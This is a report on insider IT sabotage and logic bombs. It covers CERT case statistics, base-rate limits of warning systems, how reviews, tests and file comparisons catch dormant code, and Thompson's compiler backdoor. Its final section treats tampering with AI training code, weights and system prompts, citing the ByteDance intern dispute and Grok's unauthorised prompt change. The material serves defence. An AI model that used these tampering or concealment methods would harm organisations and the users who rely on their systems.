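| Behavioural warning signs were often visible, but the organisation ignored them | 97% had come to the attention of supervisors or co-workers |
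| Organisations often failed to detect technical warning signs | 87% had shown signs that the organisation missed |
| Insiders used hidden access paths, and most attacked after their employment ended | 75% had created such paths; in the 49-case study, 59% were former employees or contractors |
| Weak physical and electronic access controls made sabotage easier | 93% had exploited them |

Summaries of the model give different numbers of cases. The technical report gives 30 in both its abstract and its account of the method, which explains that only 30 of the 49 files held enough information. The abstract of the version that Moore and colleagues published as a book chapter gives 54, which is more than the 49 sabotage cases in the original study and does not fit the percentages. Twenty-nine out of 30 rounds to 97%, but no whole number out of 54 does. The figures in the table therefore come from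 30 cases or fewer. The 75% must come from fewer than 30, because no whole number out of 30 rounds to 75%, so the researchers probably lacked that information for some cases.

The first two observations fit every insider partly because their definitions are broad. Personal predispositions include serious mental health disorders and arrests, but also personality conflicts, poor hygiene and misuse of expenses. Unmet expectations include a disappointing bonus and poor relations with colleagues. An investigator who read the files of 30 honest administrators might find something similar in many of them.

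The word "ignored" in the fourth observation also overstates the evidence. The 97% shows only that other people had noticed the behaviour. In the 2005 study, such behaviour had consequences in 74% of the cases where someone had noticed it. Managers may have treated lateness or rudeness as an ordinary personnel matter without connecting it to the safety of their servers.

Moore and colleagues also overstate one of the earlier findings. They write that 92% of insiders attacked after a negative event at work, but Keeney and colleagues had reported that 92% acted after a specific event, and gave work-related events as examples.

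### People missing from the files

The incidents date from 1996 to 2002, when companies connected to one another and to their staff very differently than they do now. CERT kept collecting cases, and its database had 116 American sabotage cases by the time of *Combat IT Sabotage*, a set of conference slides by Cappelli and Montelibano (2011). *Chapter 1. Overview*, from a later CERT book, again describes technical users with privileged access who want revenge for something that happened at work.

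This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because researchers found the newer cases in much the same way as the older ones. CERT's *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure* describes more than 700 incidents of sabotage, fraud, theft and espionage, and in each an American court had found the insider guilty. *Insider Threat Incidents Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019), from CERT's parent, the Software Engineering Institute, still limits its statistics to malicious incidents in the United States with public information available. Neither source can show whether saboteurs in other countries behave the same way.

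Relying on prosecuted cases is a particular problem when studying logic bombs. Of the 49 insiders in the 2005 study, 90% faced criminal charges, so somebody must have recognised the damage as deliberate, traced it to a person and reported it. A careful saboteur whose code passed for an ordinary fault would not appear in case records, nor would Tinley if Siemens had never opened his scripts. People who get caught may also be angrier or more talkative than those who don't, which would make warning signs look more common than they are.

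The files also lack a comparison group of employees who had similar grievances and did nothing. At Medco, prosecutors accused Lin, who had kept his job, and none of the four administrators who were laid off. Watching only for staff with reason to resent the layoffs would have directed suspicion first at those four.

A sign that nearly every saboteur shows is of little use if most honest employees show it too. Suppose that 80% of saboteurs but only 20% of other staff have worried a supervisor in the past year. The sign is then four times as common among saboteurs, but in a company of 10,000 it still applies to about 2,000 people. The 80% is supported by the 2005 study, but the 20% is a guess, because the study didn't examine ordinary staff. Hindsight may also have raised the 80%, since people are more likely to remember that a colleague used to shout in meetings after he has wiped the servers.

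CERT acknowledges much of this. Cappelli and Montelibano list among their caveats that "we only have data on criminals" and that their recommendations could produce many false positives. Moore and colleagues say that findings from such case comparisons cannot be applied to other cases with any confidence. A better study would follow employees over time, but sabotage is so rare that the study would need an enormous group to observe more than a few cases.

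### What newer surveys measure

Surveys include organisations that never went to court, but they usually cover insider incidents in general. *Understanding Insider Risk* (Osterritter, 2022) presents results from surveys that CERT and its partners ran between 2004 and 2018. Depending on the year, roughly a third to just over half of the organisations reported an insider incident, but these figures don't show how many suffered sabotage.

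More recent figures come from security vendors and also combine sabotage with other insider incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* covers a 2026 report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, for the vendor DTEX. The report groups sabotage with data theft, fraud and unauthorised disclosure, at an average annual cost of $4.7 million per organisation. According to Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* (2026), all 354 organisations had experienced at least one significant insider incident in the past year, and a sample chosen that way cannot show how common such incidents are.

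Mimecast (2026) surveyed 2,500 security and IT decision-makers in nine countries and found that 42% of organisations reported a rise in malicious insider incidents. The company also reported an average of six insider incidents a month at $13.1 million each. That would cost the average organisation more than $940 million a year, nearly 50 times the $19.5 million total in the Ponemon report. Either at least one of these estimates is badly wrong, or they measure very different things.

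Workplaces have also changed since the original cases. *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency added advice on remote work and AI in September 2026. This advice does not supply the missing comparison group, though it may well be sensible.

### One saboteur among 10,000

A warning system can be accurate by most standards and still flag mostly innocent people. If one of a company's 10,000 staff is a saboteur, a system that has a 90% chance of flagging the saboteur and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 100 innocent people.

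One per cent of the other 9,999 employees is about 100 people. The expected number of saboteurs among those flagged is 0.9, so the chance that any one flagged person is the saboteur is:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%

A manager who treated everyone on the list as a suspect would be wrong more than 99 times out of 100, and there would be a one in ten chance that the real saboteur was not on it. People often overlook how rare their target is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, credits Stefan Axelsson with applying the idea in 2000 to computer intrusions.

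The assumed 1% is close to the false alarm rate that Erbacher reports for most machine-learning methods of detecting intrusions. He writes that only a rare exception gets down to 0.1%. Those methods classify activity on computers, so the rates do not translate directly to people. A system that checks staff every day would also keep adding innocent names to the list.

Companies have several ways to improve the odds.

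| Method | Innocent people flagged | Chance of flagging the saboteur | Chance that a flagged person is the saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, all staff | About 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| False flags cut to one in a thousand | About 10 | 90% | 8% |
| Original system, applied only to 200 administrators, one of whom is the saboteur | About 2 | 90% | 31% |
| Two unrelated systems that must both flag the person | About 1 | 81% | 45% |
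| Two systems, where half the innocent people flagged by one are also flagged by the other | About 50 | 81% | 1.6% |

Looking only at administrators means far fewer innocent people could be flagged. The 2005 study gives some support for this approach, since about 90% of the insiders had administrator or other privileged access when they were hired. But the company would miss a saboteur outside that group.

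The real accuracy of detection methods is hard to establish because researchers usually test them on the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, which contains artificial emails, logins and file records. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which introduces a rival dataset, criticises the CERT data for its limited variety of behaviour. A low false alarm rate on artificial employees may not hold for real ones, who have family emergencies and work odd hours before deadlines.

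### Combining behaviour with technical signs

CERT recommends looking at behavioural and technical warnings together. Moore and colleagues argue that behavioural signs alone suggest some risk, and that both kinds together suggest more. They suggest that companies log a reasonable amount of everyone's activity and look more closely only at employees who have worried their managers, after taking legal advice. Cappelli and Montelibano likewise propose auditing what privileged users do, especially those already "on the HR radar".

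Requiring both signs can reduce 100 false flags to about one if the signs are largely unrelated in honest staff. But a difficult system migration may lead an honest administrator to work at night, change many files and lose his temper with colleagues. If such overlaps are common, requiring the second sign clears far fewer innocent people, as the last row of the table shows.

Waiting for more evidence also means missing some saboteurs. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) examines this mathematically for honeypots, decoys that a company sets up to see who interacts with them. A company that has one honeypot and acts only on a second contact will never flag an employee who touches it only once, whether that employee is honest or a saboteur. The same could happen with delayed code, because an insider who needs one short session to plant it may never produce a second technical sign.

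Some technical checks do not require suspecting anyone. Keeney and colleagues recommend keeping a trusted record of each computer's files and investigating unexpected changes, whoever made them. An alert would then be about a changed file that a colleague can read, instead of an employee's mood or attendance.

### A hearing before a reprimand

Keeney and colleagues also recommend formal grievance procedures and other ways for employees to raise complaints. They argue that an employee who gets a fair hearing may have less reason to seek revenge. Moore and colleagues add counselling and regular conversations about what the job will involve, so that disappointment does not build up unnoticed.

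False alarms do much less harm when the response is an offer of help. A company that offers a conversation to 100 employees who mean it no harm loses some time and may settle a few genuine complaints. Investigating the same employees may create the resentment that the model treats as a step towards sabotage. Moore and colleagues warn that excessive monitoring can lower morale. Osterritter lists inadequate investigation and summary dismissal among responses that can raise the risk.

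There is little evidence that these measures prevent sabotage. Moore and colleagues state that their proposals come from expert opinion and that the case files rarely showed whether a countermeasure worked. Flynn, Clark and colleagues, in *Four Insider IT Sabotage Mitigation Patterns and an Initial Effectiveness Analysis*, later examined four sets of countermeasures against 46 relevant cases. Past cases can suggest where a measure might have helped, but they give little evidence of how often it would burden honest staff. Osterritter writes that fair treatment and support from supervisors have reduced misbehaviour by insiders, a wider category than sabotage, and recommends combining them with ordinary security controls.

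A hearing would not resolve every complaint, and it may come too late. Duronio's supervisor passed on his demand for a written contract, but according to the government, the code was already on the branch servers by then. Makwana acted on the afternoon he lost his job, which left little time for a grievance procedure, although Fannie Mae had known for two weeks that he was in trouble.

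## Why did reviews and tests miss the hidden code?

A company can find a logic bomb without suspecting anyone by having a second person read each change, comparing files with an earlier copy, or testing programs before using them. Published accounts of the cases describe gaps in some of these safeguards but don't mention others, partly because prosecutors had to prove who planted the code, not how well the company had guarded against it.

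In the table, "absent" means that an account describes the safeguard as missing, and "bypassed" means that the company had the safeguard but the insider got around it. "Not documented" means that the accounts don't show whether the company had it.

| Safeguard | UBS PaineWebber | Fannie Mae | Omega Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-person review | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented; Lloyd was the only administrator |
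| Change control | Absent as a technical barrier: about 40 administrators could install software freely | Bypassed: Makwana kept root access despite a ban on releasing scripts | Not documented |
| Separation of development from production | Bypassed: Duronio could reach both | Bypassed: Makwana could reach both | Not documented; someone tested the code on the working network |
| File comparison | Not documented | Not documented before the discovery; engineers compared dated server copies afterwards | Not documented |
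| Independent logs | Absent for UBS's own remote-access records, which a root user could edit; Verizon kept others | Logs present, with no documented use before the discovery | Not documented |
| Prompt removal of access | Not documented; the code was already in place | Absent: access lasted until late evening | Present, but the code was already in place |
| Protected backups | Absent for about 20% of servers, which had no backups | Not documented; the code never ran | Absent: according to the government, only Lloyd handled the tapes |

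Dark Reading's *Let The UBS Trial Be A Warning To You* reports that the UBS administrators who shared the root password could install software and change anything they liked on the network. UBS may have had a written rule about approval, but an administrator could have ignored it. UBS also had separate development servers, but the separation could not stop someone whose account worked on both. One login record in the slides by Belani and Jones shows Duronio's account logging in to the administration server for three minutes from a machine with a development server's name.

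Fannie Mae's change control had failed once before. Nye's affidavit implies that Makwana's earlier, faulty script had needed his supervisor's approval.

Only a few of these points are clear for Siemens, Medco and Eaton. At Siemens, Tinley's password blocked any review by a second person, and at Eaton, promptly removing Lu's access triggered his code.

### CERT's studies of programmers

In *Spotlight On*, Cappelli, Caron and colleagues (2008) searched CERT's database of more than 200 insider cases and found 15 in which the insider had used programming techniques. Only two of the 15 insiders worked as programmers. Five were system administrators, and the rest included two students and a salesman. Thirteen altered system programs, and six used logic bombs. Only two got into the systems after losing their jobs, so removing access promptly could have helped in few of these cases.

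The researchers concluded that in all 15 cases, change controls might have exposed the insider's changes before deployment. Some of the organisations already had tools that recorded changes to critical software. But either the tools let one person release software without approval from a second trusted person, or nobody audited the records for unauthorised changes.

In one of the 15 cases, an IT manager at a state agency disabled a single line of a program that notified the security office whenever someone used a certain function. With the notices switched off, he committed fraud for more than two years. A reviewer looking for suspicious new commands could have missed this, because he had only disabled an existing line.

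*Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and colleagues, 2009) describes a very similar fraud, possibly the same one. Each time someone built a new version of a program, that organisation's software produced a report listing the changed files and the account responsible, but nobody monitored these reports during the year and a half of the fraud. At another organisation, a change control system tracked every edit to the public website, but nobody had to approve an edit before it appeared. A college intern published a joke on the site before leaving for the summer and caused a scandal.

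A record can also name the wrong person. The programmer who made his employer's product insert stray letters did so by adding two lines of code from his project leader's computer, which the leader often left logged in and unattended. The company's system therefore recorded the change under the leader's name. According to the 2009 guide, the lines were in the product for about a year before they took effect. Anyone who compared versions during that time could have seen them, regardless of whose name was on the change.

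The 2008 finding has limits. The researchers did not say how many organisations had the recording tools, and they judged in hindsight what might have worked. They also had no comparison group of companies that required a second approval, so they could not estimate how much sabotage this requirement prevents.

Collins, Cappelli and colleagues (2013), in *Spotlight On*, updated the study when the database had grown to more than 700 cases. They found 49 that involved programming, coincidentally the same as the number of sabotage cases in the 2005 study. Of the 49 insiders, 34 were current employees or contractors at the time of the attack and 13 were former ones. The insiders most often used their own accounts, with access the organisation had given them.

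The update added that other employees were the most common source of reports and that system failures accounted for 20% of detections. Logs helped in a large majority of cases, but mainly to establish how far the attack had gone. Similarly, at Fannie Mae, an engineer found the code before reading the logs.

Collins and colleagues did not repeat the finding about second approvals, so it still depends on the original 15 cases. In their introduction, they claim that CERT's recommendations could have prevented all the attacks or exposed them earlier, but in their conclusion they claim prevention for "many, if not all". Some of their case summaries also need checking against court records. In one that matches the UBS case, the administrator quits because the company suspects him of malicious activity, but Duronio's supervisor described a dispute over pay.

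According to the 2009 guide, reviews miss changes to established systems because organisations often required code reviews for new systems, then relaxed their controls once the software was stable. CERT found more insider incidents during maintenance than during initial development, and several insiders added malicious code to systems that by then rarely changed. An unexpected edit should be easier to notice in such a system, but only if someone still checks for changes.

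### The chance of meeting the trigger

Testers run a program and check whether it does what it should. A program with a logic bomb passes unless the test happens to trigger the bomb, because until then it behaves normally. The storage check at Fannie Mae gave the right results every morning even with the malicious lines at the end of its file.

Cappelli and colleagues recommended regression testing by independent testers, who rerun earlier tests after a change to check that everything still works, and wrote that this can be effective against malicious code. These tests can expose code that does damage at once or breaks something by accident, but they are a poor way to find dormant code.

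The chance of success is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. If each test meets the trigger with probability *p*, it misses with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, all *n* of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one meets the trigger is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each test has a chance *p* of meeting the trigger, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence of meeting it at least once, that chance must fall to 0.05. When *p* is small, this takes about 3/*p* tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Halving *p* therefore doubles the number of tests needed.

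Duronio's code was set to delete files on any Monday in March, April or May, and there were 13 such Mondays in 2002. Testers who used the computer's real date in January or February could not have triggered it, however many tests they ran. If they had set the clock to a random day of that year for each test, each test would have had a 13/365 chance, or about 3.6%, of triggering it.

| Trigger | Days in the year that set it off | Chance of meeting it in 20 random tests | Random tests for 95% confidence |
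|---|---|---|---|
| UBS: Mondays in March, April and May 2002 | 13 | 52% | 83 |
| Fannie Mae: 31 January 2009 | 1 | 5% | 1,092 |

The 52% figure is a high estimate. It applies only if each test runs past 9:30 in the morning and the testers restart the trigger program after changing the clock, since the program might otherwise still be in one of its ten-day pauses. If they also picked the time of day at random and ran each test for only a few minutes, their chance in 20 tests would fall to about 35%.

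Instead of choosing days at random, testers could step through all 365 days of a year. They would be certain to reach either trigger if they chose the right year. They would have to use an isolated copy of the system, since a successful test would start deleting files.

Triggers that stay active after their date are much easier to find. Lloyd's code would run at the first login after 30 July 1996, and Tinley's spreadsheets failed after a certain date. In both cases, a single test with the clock set a few years ahead should have produced the failure when the tester logged in or opened the file. Such a test takes little effort, but someone at Siemens would have had to think of testing an order spreadsheet with the clock set to 2020.

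Changing the clock won't activate code whose trigger doesn't depend on the time. To set off Lu's code, Eaton's testers would have had to disable his account in a copy of the company's user directory. If they had disabled one account chosen at random from 1,000, the chance of triggering the code, *p*, would have been one in a thousand. Another administrator in the 2008 study put a logic bomb in a script that ran when log files reached a certain size. A newly built test machine has short logs, so a brief test might end before they reach that size.

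Programmers can also measure which lines of a program ran during a test. A dormant payload would be among the lines that did not run, so a reviewer could start reading there. However, many legitimate programs contain code for rare emergencies, which ordinary tests do not run either.

Sometimes an insider sabotages the tests themselves. Collins and colleagues describe a technical manager at a computer manufacturer who spent five months disrupting tests of a new product by reformatting disks, cutting cables and falsifying logs. Nothing the company changed made the product stable. The problems stopped when it moved the tests to another site and limited access to a smaller group that excluded him. They returned when he got remote access to the new system, and monitoring linked him to the sabotage. He had no dormant code to hide, but the company could not rely on the test results while he had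 access to the tests.

### Inactive code is still readable

A dormant logic bomb is part of a stored file, so someone can find it without meeting its trigger condition. A file comparison works on any day between planting and damage, whereas a test has to recreate the date or event that triggers the code.

The procedure starts with a system that staff have good reason to trust. For every important file, they compute a checksum, a short value that changes if the file changes, and store the list elsewhere. Later they compute the checksums again and look for changed, new or missing files. In the 2009 guide, Cappelli and colleagues recommend doing this with software that scans computers on a schedule. They warn that a basic inventory of program versions and disk use is easy to defeat. Their example checksum methods, MD5 and SHA-1, are too weak for this purpose because researchers have found ways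 to make two different files with the same checksum. Newer methods such as SHA-256 do not have this weakness.

A checksum shows that a file has changed but not how. If the file is a readable script, staff can then compare the old and new versions line by line. At Fannie Mae, the gap that hid the code from someone reading the file from the top would have made it easier to spot in a comparison.

Duronio had compiled his trigger, so a line-by-line comparison would not have shown what it did. But his delivery script left three new programs and an altered start-up file on each branch server. If staff had checked the branches against a trusted copy, they would have found the same four differences on about 1,000 machines. They could then have asked who had approved the programs without first working out what they did.

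How often staff compare the files matters when the dormant period is short. Makwana's code was set to wait 99 days, so at least three monthly comparisons would have fallen within that period. Das's code waited only two to four days before it damaged the Army's payroll system. A weekly comparison on a fixed day unrelated to his plans would have had a 29% to 57% chance of falling within that period, while a daily one would have been in time.

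Comparison also produces false alarms, since every legitimate update changes files. Staff can rule out most of these by matching differences to approved changes and investigating only the rest, but this requires good change records. In a company where administrators edit servers freely, as they apparently could at UBS, almost every difference is unexplained, and staff may soon stop checking them.

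### Who controls the trusted copy?

An administrator who can change both the working file and the trusted copy can hide a change by making them match. In the 2009 guide, Cappelli and colleagues note that system administrators are usually the people who approve changes, and that some insiders altered change logs or sabotaged backups. Because Lloyd controlled Omega's tapes, the company had no earlier copy to restore, and it would have had none to compare with the working files.

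The guide therefore recommends that someone other than the person who made a change check the result. Belani and Jones similarly recommend sending records of administrators' work to a central location and, as far as possible, having people who do not run the systems read them. A dishonest administrator acting alone can then no longer change both the system and the evidence, although someone still has to be trusted to administer the central machine.

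The copy must also be older than the malicious code. If Fannie Mae's engineers had relied only on the server copy from the day after Makwana's dismissal, the destructive files would have looked like part of the normal system.

When malicious code has been there from the beginning, reviewers have no clean copy to compare it with. One 18-year-old web developer in the guide put backdoors into his employer's software while writing it and later used them to drive the company out of business. Someone would have had to read the original code to find the backdoors. CERT found few cases like this.

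### Hurried reviews and emergency changes

A reviewer with many changes to approve may read the description of a change instead of the change itself, especially for routine scripts by a trusted colleague. Showing only the altered lines gives the reviewer less to read. The two lines that the programmer added to his employer's product would have taken less than a minute to read, though the reviewer would still have had to ask why a communication program needed them.

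In an emergency, such as a server failing at night, an administrator may have to make a repair before anyone can review it, so companies build in ways to skip the usual checks. Cappelli and colleagues found that several insiders had used these functions to commit their crimes. Their guide recommends additional checks on any data that staff change this way.

A review the morning after an emergency change is too late to stop a payload that deletes files at once, but it can still catch a logic bomb set for a date three months away. Companies could therefore allow urgent changes without approval and require a second person to examine each one within a day. Reviewers would have had little time to catch Das's code, but plenty to catch Makwana's and Lin's.

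### Thompson's compromised compiler

Programmers write most large programs as readable source code, which a program called a compiler translates into the machine instructions that the computer runs. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, argued in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that anyone who relies on source code, however carefully they read it, also has to trust the compiler.

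Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust" describes an attack in stages. The attacker first alters the compiler so that it recognises the source code of the Unix login program and adds a secret password when translating it. Reviewers would find nothing wrong in the login program's source, because the compiler adds the password later, but they would find the alteration if they read the compiler's source.

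The attacker therefore adds another alteration. Programmers use an existing compiler to build the next version, so the altered compiler is made to recognise its own source code and insert both alterations into the new version. After one such build, the attacker can restore the compiler's original source. From then on, compiling that clean source still produces an altered compiler, which adds the secret password when it compiles the login program. Someone could read every line of source code for both programs and find no trace of the attack.

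Thompson's example was a backdoor, but a compiler could insert a logic bomb in the same way. No insider in the prosecuted cases is known to have tried this. They could change working systems directly, which was easier.

File comparison offers partial protection, because comparing a tampered compiler with a trusted copy from before the attack would expose the change. Without such a copy, a company can use a second compiler and a method called diverse double-compiling, which David A. Wheeler worked out in 2005. The company compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, uses the result to compile the same code again, and compares the final program with the suspect compiler. If the source code corresponds to the suspect compiler and the process always gives identical output, a difference points to tampering. The method fails if both compilers contain the same attack, so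 they should have unrelated origins.

### When does another approver help?

After Duronio's conviction, prosecutor V. Grady O'Malley told Network Computing that security measures make no difference if the person a company trusts to protect its system wants to attack it. He is right about companies where one administrator controls every safeguard. To prevent that situation, the consultant Ken van Wyk recommended in the same article that one administrator write code and a second approve it before it goes live. This works only if the system blocks the release of unapproved code. Cappelli and colleagues likewise say that no one should be technically able to release a change without a second user's action.

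It also requires at least two administrators, and the guide acknowledges that many small organisations cannot afford them. Omega had one. A company in this position could pay an outside specialist to examine changes occasionally. This would be slower, but someone else would still see the code.

Adding reviewers, like adding tests, can improve the odds of catching malicious code. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing it, two working independently will both miss it 25% of the time, and with three, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time. If the second and third approve because the first did, the chance of missing it stays at 50%, even with three approvals on record.

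Adding approvers can make each reviewer less careful. Suppose three reviewers each count on the others to read the change properly, and each has a 20% chance of noticing the code. All three will miss it about 51% of the time, slightly more often than a single reviewer with a 50% chance of noticing it. These percentages are illustrative, since CERT did not measure how often reviewers find malicious code.

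Independence also depends on who the approvers work for. In one fraud in the 2009 guide, a supervisor took payments to alter asylum decisions. He sometimes approved a case himself and sometimes asked a subordinate to approve it, so a second name on a decision did not mean it had been independently reviewed. In another fraud, a currency trader hid $691 million of illegal trades with the help of software he had written. When auditors raised concerns with the trader's supervisor, who was also in charge of them, he told them to drop the matter because he was afraid the trader would quit.

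Approvers can also conspire. At least one other insider took part in almost a third of CERT's cases of information theft for financial gain, and in half of the cases where insiders altered information for money. A saboteur who wants revenge has less to offer an accomplice than a fraudster, who can share the money. Still, Collins and colleagues report that three employees of an insurance data company sabotaged its network together for more than eight months, then each demanded over $150,000 to settle a discrimination claim.

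Approvers are more likely to catch different mistakes if they do different work. One could read the changed lines, another could compare the released files with the approved version, and a third could test the program with the clock set ahead. If all three read the same description, they may all miss a line that it leaves out.

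## Can records and checksums reveal tampering with AI training code or model weights?

In August 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of an AI model. Training uses large amounts of data to repeatedly adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The company and the intern still disagree about what he did, but neither has suggested that he hid a logic bomb in the weights.

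### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* quotes the company as saying the intern had been "maliciously interfering" with a project run by its advertising technology team. ByteDance said this had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models. Online posts had claimed that he disrupted more than 8,000 advanced processors and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated but did not publish its own figure.

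ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. A Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2024) called it unusual to sue an intern, especially for so much. According to Yang (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, the first court treated Tian's conduct as a breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his wages. ByteDance appealed, and iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the appeal was still pending.

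Tian admitted on a podcast that month that he had stopped another intern's training jobs with a program he had asked GPT to write, but he denied "poisoning" a model. Hours after the podcast appeared, former colleagues published a long technical report that contradicted him. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarised the report and warned that it gave only one side.

| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
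|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March to 30 July 2024 |
| What he did | Tampered with code used in a research project | Stopped or froze another intern's jobs about five times | Secretly changed code so that the failures looked like hardware faults |
| Why | Unhappy with how the team shared out its resources | The other intern kept stopping colleagues' jobs, and managers did nothing | Dispute his explanation |

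ByteDance's dates and explanation of the motive come from the lawsuit, as reported in TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The colleagues' report has not been tested in public, and Tian had not answered it by mid-October. iFeng checked the backgrounds of the people who signed it, which supports its authenticity but not its technical claims. The colleagues argue that the first project affected could hardly have been taking computing power from others, because it used fewer than 100 processors.

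If the colleagues are right, the failures went unexplained for months, as they did at Siemens. Large training runs often fail for innocent reasons. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), a paper about the company's own systems, describes hardware errors, invalid numbers and stalled jobs as common when training uses tens of thousands of processors. An engineer who finds a stalled job will therefore suspect the equipment first. With a record of the exact code each job ran, the engineer could check whether it matched the approved version before replacing any hardware.

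An unnamed industry source quoted by Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* blamed a lack of "permission isolation", which means giving each person access only to the files and jobs they need. This is an outsider's opinion, but Huxiu reports that the first project kept prepared training data on a server shared by the whole group. Even by Tian's account, an intern stopped a colleague's work several times before anyone took away his access.

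### A deletion in Beijing and Grok's instructions

A criminal case in Beijing involved the deletion of an AI company's data and models, but the damage was immediate. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes an engineer, surnamed Wang, whose department moved its work to new servers in the summer of 2024. The company told staff they would lose access to the old ones. About a month later, Wang's old account still worked, with full administrative rights. He used it to start deleting another department's files, then went home. Maintenance staff stopped the deletion after 17 hours, but 89 terabytes of training material and models had already been removed.

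Wang said he thought nobody needed the files. Investigators concluded that he was making room for an acquaintance's model, which he had agreed to run on the company's equipment. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal. A checksum would not have prevented the loss, but closing his old account on time would have, and a separate backup would have limited it.

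On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up violence against white people in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the written instructions that a chatbot receives along with each user's question. This is the best-known case of an unauthorised change to a working AI product, though it involved neither training code nor weights. In a statement printed in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and had "circumvented" its code review process for prompts.

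This was the second such incident in three months. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for biased answers in February. Both explanations come from xAI, and no court has examined them. The altered prompt took effect immediately, so users noticed it within a day. An instruction that applied only after a certain date would have been closer to a logic bomb, though it would still have been in plain language that any colleague could read.

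xAI promised extra checks on employees' changes and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Outsiders can now compare one published version with the next. They still have to trust xAI that the published prompt is the one Grok is using.

No court or company has publicly reported an insider hiding a logic bomb in a model's weights, including in 2025 and 2026. The prosecuted cases can suggest which records an AI company should keep, but they can't show how well those records work against this kind of tampering.

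### What each step of training leaves behind

Developers begin with data, such as text or images, and training code that reads it. They also choose settings, including how much of each kind of data to use and how far the weights may move at each step. At a typical step, the program takes a small batch of data, measures the model's errors and changes the weights slightly to reduce them. In the simplest form:

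new weights = old weights − *η* × *g*

Here *g* is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the errors grow fastest, and *η* is a setting called the learning rate. Because each step starts from the result of the one before, a change to the data or code early in training can affect all later weights. The program regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so it can resume after a failure. The last checkpoint may become the finished model, or developers may train it further on other data.

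| Step | What an insider might change | Record that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Examples or their labels | Checksums of the data files, with a list of approved changes |
| Writing the training code | The program or a library it uses | Version history and review records |
| Choosing settings | The learning rate or the mix of data | A saved copy of the settings for each run |
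| Training | The running job or a checkpoint | Job logs and a checksum for each checkpoint |
| Storing the weights | The finished file | A checksum or signature made when training ended |
| Putting the model into use | The file the server loads, or the system prompt | A log of releases and a version history of prompts |

The records are more useful when they refer to one another. A record of the training between two checkpoints could contain the checksums of the data, code, settings, starting weights and final weights, along with the name of the person who started the job. An investigator could then trace a released model back to the exact code and data that produced it. In 2008, by contrast, Fannie Mae's engineers had to restore old copies of two servers to find out when someone had added the destructive files.

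Checkpoints also allow a test that doesn't require repeating any training. The final weights of one segment should be the starting weights of the next, so their checksums should match. If they differ, something changed the file in storage. This test detects direct editing of a checkpoint between segments, but not a change to the running program, because the program will save the altered weights as its normal result.

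Whether records and checksums can reveal tampering depends on who writes them. If the training program reports its own checksums, an insider who can alter the program may be able to alter the report too. A separate system should therefore compute the checksums and send them to storage that the training team can't edit. Companies keep administrators' logs on another machine for the same reason.

Training data is the hardest part to cover. It may come from thousands of sources, and the company may filter and recombine it many times before use. A checksum of the final files can show that nobody changed them afterwards, but not whether somebody had already added misleading examples. To check that, the company would also need checksums of the data at each earlier stage and the code that processed it between stages.

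### Signing the weights

A checksum works on weights the same way it does on a script. A model with 70 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes. Its SHA-256 checksum is only 64 characters long, and changing a single weight produces a completely different checksum. But a mismatch is harder to interpret in weights than in a script, where an engineer can read the added lines. Comparing two versions of a weights file can show which numbers changed and by how much, but engineers have to test the model to learn how the changes affect its behavior.

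Anyone who can replace both the file and its published checksum can still deceive a user. A digital signature deals with this problem by linking the checksum to a secret key:

1. The signer computes the checksum of the file.
2. The signer uses a private key, which nobody else should have, to produce a signature from the checksum.
3. The user computes the checksum again from the file they received.
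4. The user checks the signature against this checksum with the signer's public key, which anyone may have.

If someone has changed the file, the check fails. An attacker can compute a new checksum for the altered file but can't produce a matching signature without the private key.

Software companies already signed programs this way, and Google (2023) proposed doing the same for models. It recommended two existing tools, the signing service Sigstore and SLSA, a framework for recording how software was built. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a signing tool designed for models. It can sign models of any format or size, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). OpenSSF says signing matters because the team that deploys a model often didn't train it and needs a way to check what it has received.

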